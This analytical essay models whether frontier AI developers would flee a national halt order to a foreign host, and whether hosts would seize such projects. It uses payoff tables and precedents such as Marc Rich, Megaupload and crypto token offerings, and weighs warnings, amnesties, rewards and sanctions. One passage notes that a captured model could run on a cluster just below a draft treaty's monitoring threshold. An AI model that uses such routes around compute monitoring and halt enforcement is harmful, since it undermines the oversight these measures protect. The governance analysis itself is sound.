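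| Discount factor (δ) | Surviving share after capture (φ) | Host's smallest share | What the project keeps | Gain or loss from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% | $45 billion | +$25 billion |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 91% | $9 billion | −$11 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | $5 billion | −$15 billion |

The founders would leave only in the first case. With a patient host, they would break even when φ is about 0.78. If the host kept a tenth of the researchers, as in the earlier calculation, models would have to do about 89 percent of the research without help before φ got that high. The limit in the data centre example was much lower, 41 percent, because the project there had to pay for a new data centre every five years, whereas here it pays only once, to leave.

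The third case assumes the founders are as impatient as the host. If the host's δ is 0.5 but the founders' is 0.9, the $2.5 billion a year they keep is worth $25 billion to them, and they would go.

Staying at home also has value. If there is a 30 percent chance that the home state lifts the order after two years and the company goes back to earning $10 billion a year, that chance is worth about $24 billion today, almost as much as the $25 billion gain from leaving in the first case. So fear of capture might keep a company at home if its directors also expected the halt to end, but perhaps not if they thought it permanent. They would also worry that foreign rivals would overtake them while they waited. If a host could bind itself to a 10 percent tax, the project would keep $90 billion, and the founders would leave without much hesitation.

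Founders can profit even from a host that they expect to seize the project, if the seizure comes late enough. If the host needed three years to train its own engineers and took only a 10 percent tax until then, the project would collect about $24 billion before the seizure, which is more than the move cost.

Companies seldom move to escape a rule, even where capture is not a concern. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, call such moves "relatively rare", including among companies that sell digital goods. They argue that moving costs most for companies with large, indivisible physical assets, and much less for those whose product is cheap to copy. A frontier developer fits both descriptions, because its data centre is a large physical asset and its model is cheap to copy.

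Their example of successful evasion is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and showed the results to readers in Europe. A sheltered project would similarly want to train abroad and sell at home. But governments can respond by extending their laws abroad, as Congress did in 2018 after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. If the home state and its allies closed their markets to the project and halved its value, the project would keep $22.5 billion in the first case, barely more than the cost of leaving.

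Companies have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to move abroad. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development to places with minimal oversight. Redwood Research thinks American companies can't bargain by threatening to relocate because the government could stop them. Even in countries that could not block a departure, the threat is weaker because the host could seize the company's weights and staff. An official who hears the threat can ask which host the company has in mind and how much it expects to pay.

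### Founders who would go anyway

The calculation treats founders as owners who want money. Some care more about finishing the work than about who owns it, and they would object to capture only if the host stopped the research. A host that wanted the next model would have good reason to continue it. China's treatment of Manus might reassure these founders, because the company's founders were still running it after its ownership changed. They may see capture as the loss of only their shares, which matters less to them than losing the work to a halt order.

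Others would misjudge the host, as HavenCo's founders did when they expected to control Sealand. Barnett argues that AI companies tend to have leaders who believe in the upside of building advanced AI, and they may be optimistic about hosts too. Suppose the true φ is 0.85, so that a project would keep $13.5 billion and should stay at home. If ten companies each estimate φ with some error, only those whose estimate falls below 0.78 will leave, so every company that leaves will have underestimated the danger.

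A third group would welcome the state as a partner. Founders who think a government should own this technology, or who are returning to the country they grew up in, may not count a 55 percent state share as a loss. The host might also help pay for the data centre. If it covered half of the $20 billion, the founders would gain by going at any φ below about 0.89.

The project's size also matters. A team of twenty that produces $100 million of value a year and can move for $20 million would gain by leaving for a patient host unless φ were above about 0.98. Companies with foreign offices have already done part of the move. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that many frontier American companies use foreign subsidiaries and contractors to get around regulations and taxes, and ask whether this would hinder a shutdown.

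Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that making frontier AI research a crime would cut work on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, a figure he calls speculative. He says those who might carry on include academics and poorly funded researchers with ideological motives, who would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach.

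Even if only a few percent of the work continued, it could matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the number of researchers at the top AI companies at around 5,000. If effort followed headcount, between 50 and 500 of them, or 1 to 10 percent, would continue. David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI research lab, has said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. The people who carried on might not be in that group, but a host would need only a few who were to have a serious project.

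Fear of capture therefore deters large companies with good lawyers the most, but the home state could probably stop them anyway by controlling their access to chips and banks. It has the least effect on small teams, believers and people who like the host. These groups would also resist capture the least, so a project that did arrive would probably be easier to capture than an average AI company.

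### Reliable hosts and the home state's requests

A cautious project would look for a host that respects contracts and courts. But a government that keeps its promises to investors may also keep its promises to other governments, including extradition treaties, so the hosts least likely to seize the project may be the ones most likely to send it back. This argument is untested because no host has yet had to make the choice.

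Fear of capture could be enough to keep a project at home. In the first case above, the founders end up with $45 billion if the host is reliable. If there were more than about a 56 percent chance that the host would hand them over soon after they arrived, their expected return would fall below the $20 billion cost of leaving.

Switzerland is the best counterexample. The commodities trader Marc Rich moved there in 1983, shortly before American prosecutors charged him with tax evasion and with illegally buying oil from Iran during the hostage crisis. The Swiss government refused to extradite him, and he traded from Switzerland for years without losing his company to the state. But in 2009, after American prosecutors threatened criminal charges against UBS, a bank the Swiss economy depended on, Switzerland agreed to let it disclose several thousand accounts held by American clients. A host whose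 own companies needed American chips would give way under similar pressure.

New Zealand was more cooperative. In January 2012, its police raided the home of Kim Dotcom, founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, at Washington's request. His court challenges lasted so long that the justice minister did not sign the extradition order until August 2024. Twelve years is longer than any AI project would need. But Megaupload itself shut down at the time of the raid, when American authorities seized its web addresses. A home state enforcing a halt would care more about stopping the work than about putting the founders on trial, and a law-bound host could cut off the power on the first day while its courts considered extradition.

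Some broader evidence comes from initial coin offerings, in which cryptocurrency ventures raise money by selling digital tokens. In July 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the tokens of one venture, the DAO, were securities, which implied that many other offerings were breaking the law. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) found that Europe then gained about 14 offerings a month relative to other regions. Switzerland, Estonia and Malta had offered clear guidance or friendly rules, and the shift remained when the researchers left out Europe's main crypto centres.

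This suggests that law-bound countries will take in businesses that another government has made unwelcome. But Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the American decision caused the shift, and their data usually record where an issuer registered its company, which may not be where its staff worked. The issuers also had little that a host could seize, and most were not defying an order that named them.

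The examples suggest that the matching problem is weak when one country halts alone. A host that sees the order as a foreign policy choice may refuse to enforce it, as Switzerland did with Rich, while still respecting the project's property. The problem would be much stronger under a broad treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid its parties to fund, host or otherwise assist prohibited research, and would require them to stop such research on their own territory. A project in a country that had signed would be breaking the host's own law, so only states outside the treaty would remain as possible hosts.

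### What a halting government should fear

Hold-up risk appeals to a government that has ordered a halt, because other states' bad reputations deter projects from moving abroad at no expense to the government. Before a project leaves, the home state benefits if the founders believe that every host will betray them.

If a project leaves despite fears of capture, the home state should hope those fears were wrong. Suppose that with trustworthy hosts, a project has a 10 percent chance of leaving and a 20 percent chance of being captured if it does, for an overall chance of 2 percent. If untrustworthy hosts cut the chance of leaving to 4 percent but capture 60 percent of the projects that arrive, the overall chance rises to 2.4 percent, even though departures fall by more than half. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off between fewer departures and a higher risk of capture after each one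 would exist with any others.

A completed capture would be hard to undo. The home state could demand that the host delete the model, but, as Barnett points out, nobody can verify that every copy is gone. He also argues that containing a dangerous model means monitoring the machines that could run it as well as those that could train another. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be kept in monitored facilities. The published instructions for Kimi K3 describe running it on 16 H200 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s but have more memory. A captured model of that size could therefore run on a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring.

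The host might also get the model without the researchers who knew its hazards. They would know which safety tests it had failed, which of its behaviours they could not explain and which tools they had decided not to connect it to. Some of this would be in documents, but officials who had just driven the researchers away might not know which documents mattered.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a unilateral American pause might give the United States about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If a sheltered project took its weights with it, that margin would be gone as soon as it arrived, because a frontier model would already be outside the pause.

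Capture can sometimes do less harm to the halt than a project working undisturbed under an honest host. If the government mainly worries about progress towards more powerful systems, the undisturbed project could be more dangerous because it would keep improving its models, while a host that seizes a project and loses its researchers may slow it down. If the worry is surveillance, hacking or weapons, capture is clearly worse. If models could do most of the research themselves, capture would be worse for both worries, because the host would have a model that kept improving and few people who understood it.

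The founders and the home state also fear different things. Founders lose heavily if a host seizes their shares and data centre, but they may lose almost nothing if it secretly copies the weights, since they can keep working and selling. Secret copying is probably the most likely form of capture, so the home state has the most reason to prevent it, but fear of it is the least likely to keep founders at home.

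### Warnings, amnesties, rewards and sanctions

A halting government can change both the founders' decision and the host's. The table starts from a patient host (δ = 0.9), with φ at 0.5 and V at $10 billion. A lower share in the second column makes capture less likely, and a lower sum in the third makes departure less likely. The size of each measure is again illustrative.

| Measure | Host's smallest share | What the project keeps |
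|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | $45 billion |
| Warnings persuade some staff to stay, so V falls to $8 billion | 55% | $36 billion |
| Amnesty makes staff harder to hold, so φ falls to 0.3 | 37% | $63 billion |
| Host gets $10 billion for handing the project over | 65% | $35 billion |
| Host pays a $10 billion penalty for capture | 45% | $55 billion |
| Chip embargo makes V fall by 20 percent a year | 64% | $13 billion |

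None of these measures lowers both the chance that a project moves and the chance that the host captures it. An amnesty or a penalty makes the host more trustworthy, which also makes moving there more attractive. A reward or an embargo discourages the founders from moving but makes the host more likely to capture any project that comes.

Warning staff is the cheapest measure. Scher suggests making sure that researchers understand the rules, the penalties and how to report violations. A government could also tell them about exit bans and revoked passports, which a founder recruiting for the move might leave out. But researchers may not believe a warning from the government that has just closed their project, and those who do are probably the most careful. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking key researchers or protecting whistleblowers, but some researchers might leave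 before the tracking began.

Offering staff another job might work better than a warning. A halt could force foreign researchers to leave if their visas depended on jobs it ended. Barnett and Scher ask whether changes to immigration law could keep experts in the countries that support a halt. Scher and colleagues describe precedents from the treatment of Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War. A 1992 US law offered them up to 750 visas, and an international centre set up in 1994 funded peaceful research. Paying 150 leading AI researchers $2 million a year each would cost $300 million, which is small compared with the sums in the table. But other researchers might threaten to leave to get the same offer.

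An amnesty is most useful after a project has left the country. The draft treaty would give informants and their families asylum, travel documents and secure transit, and a home state could offer similar help to former project staff who wanted to return. The prospect of safe passage gives the host a reason to treat its researchers well. But if founders expected an amnesty, it would add $18 billion to the value of leaving in this example. The home government could reduce that effect by excluding directors, setting a deadline of a few months or requiring those who return to say where copies of the weights are.

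An amnesty could also make the host suspicious. Scher proposes paying informants and cites the US securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues note that this may look like paying citizens to defect. A host that saw its researchers as potential informants might impose exit bans sooner. The researchers would also have to trust the home state, and they might not, given that China imposed exit bans on the Manus founders after they went back.

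Offering the host a reward for returning a project costs nothing unless a project flees. In the example, a believable promise of $25 billion would reduce the project's gain from leaving to zero, so the home state might never have to pay. If it did pay, it would get back the researchers and perhaps the chips, but the host could copy the weights first and still collect the reward. Some governments might invite projects in order to sell them back. Paying over many years would be safer than paying a lump sum, because the home state could stop if it found the host running the captured model. It could pay in access to AI chips under inspection, which the draft treaty already offers to its members.

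Sanctions on the project have the largest effect on the founders' decision. Under a chip embargo, the project keeps only $13 billion, which is less than the cost of leaving, although the embargo would also make the host more tempted to seize the project. Sanctions on the host are less reliable. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. Ceylon responded to the loss of American aid by nationalizing more.

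The draft treaty goes further and would allow cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Those threats might deter a host from taking a project in, but once the project had arrived, they would give the host a reason to move copies of the model to hidden sites.

Timing could ease some of these conflicts. A government could announce the embargo along with the halt order, while founders were still deciding, and approach the host about penalties for capture only after a project had arrived. Founders might guess this, but they couldn't rely on it. By approaching the host, the government would be helping to protect people who had just defied it, and its voters might not accept that.
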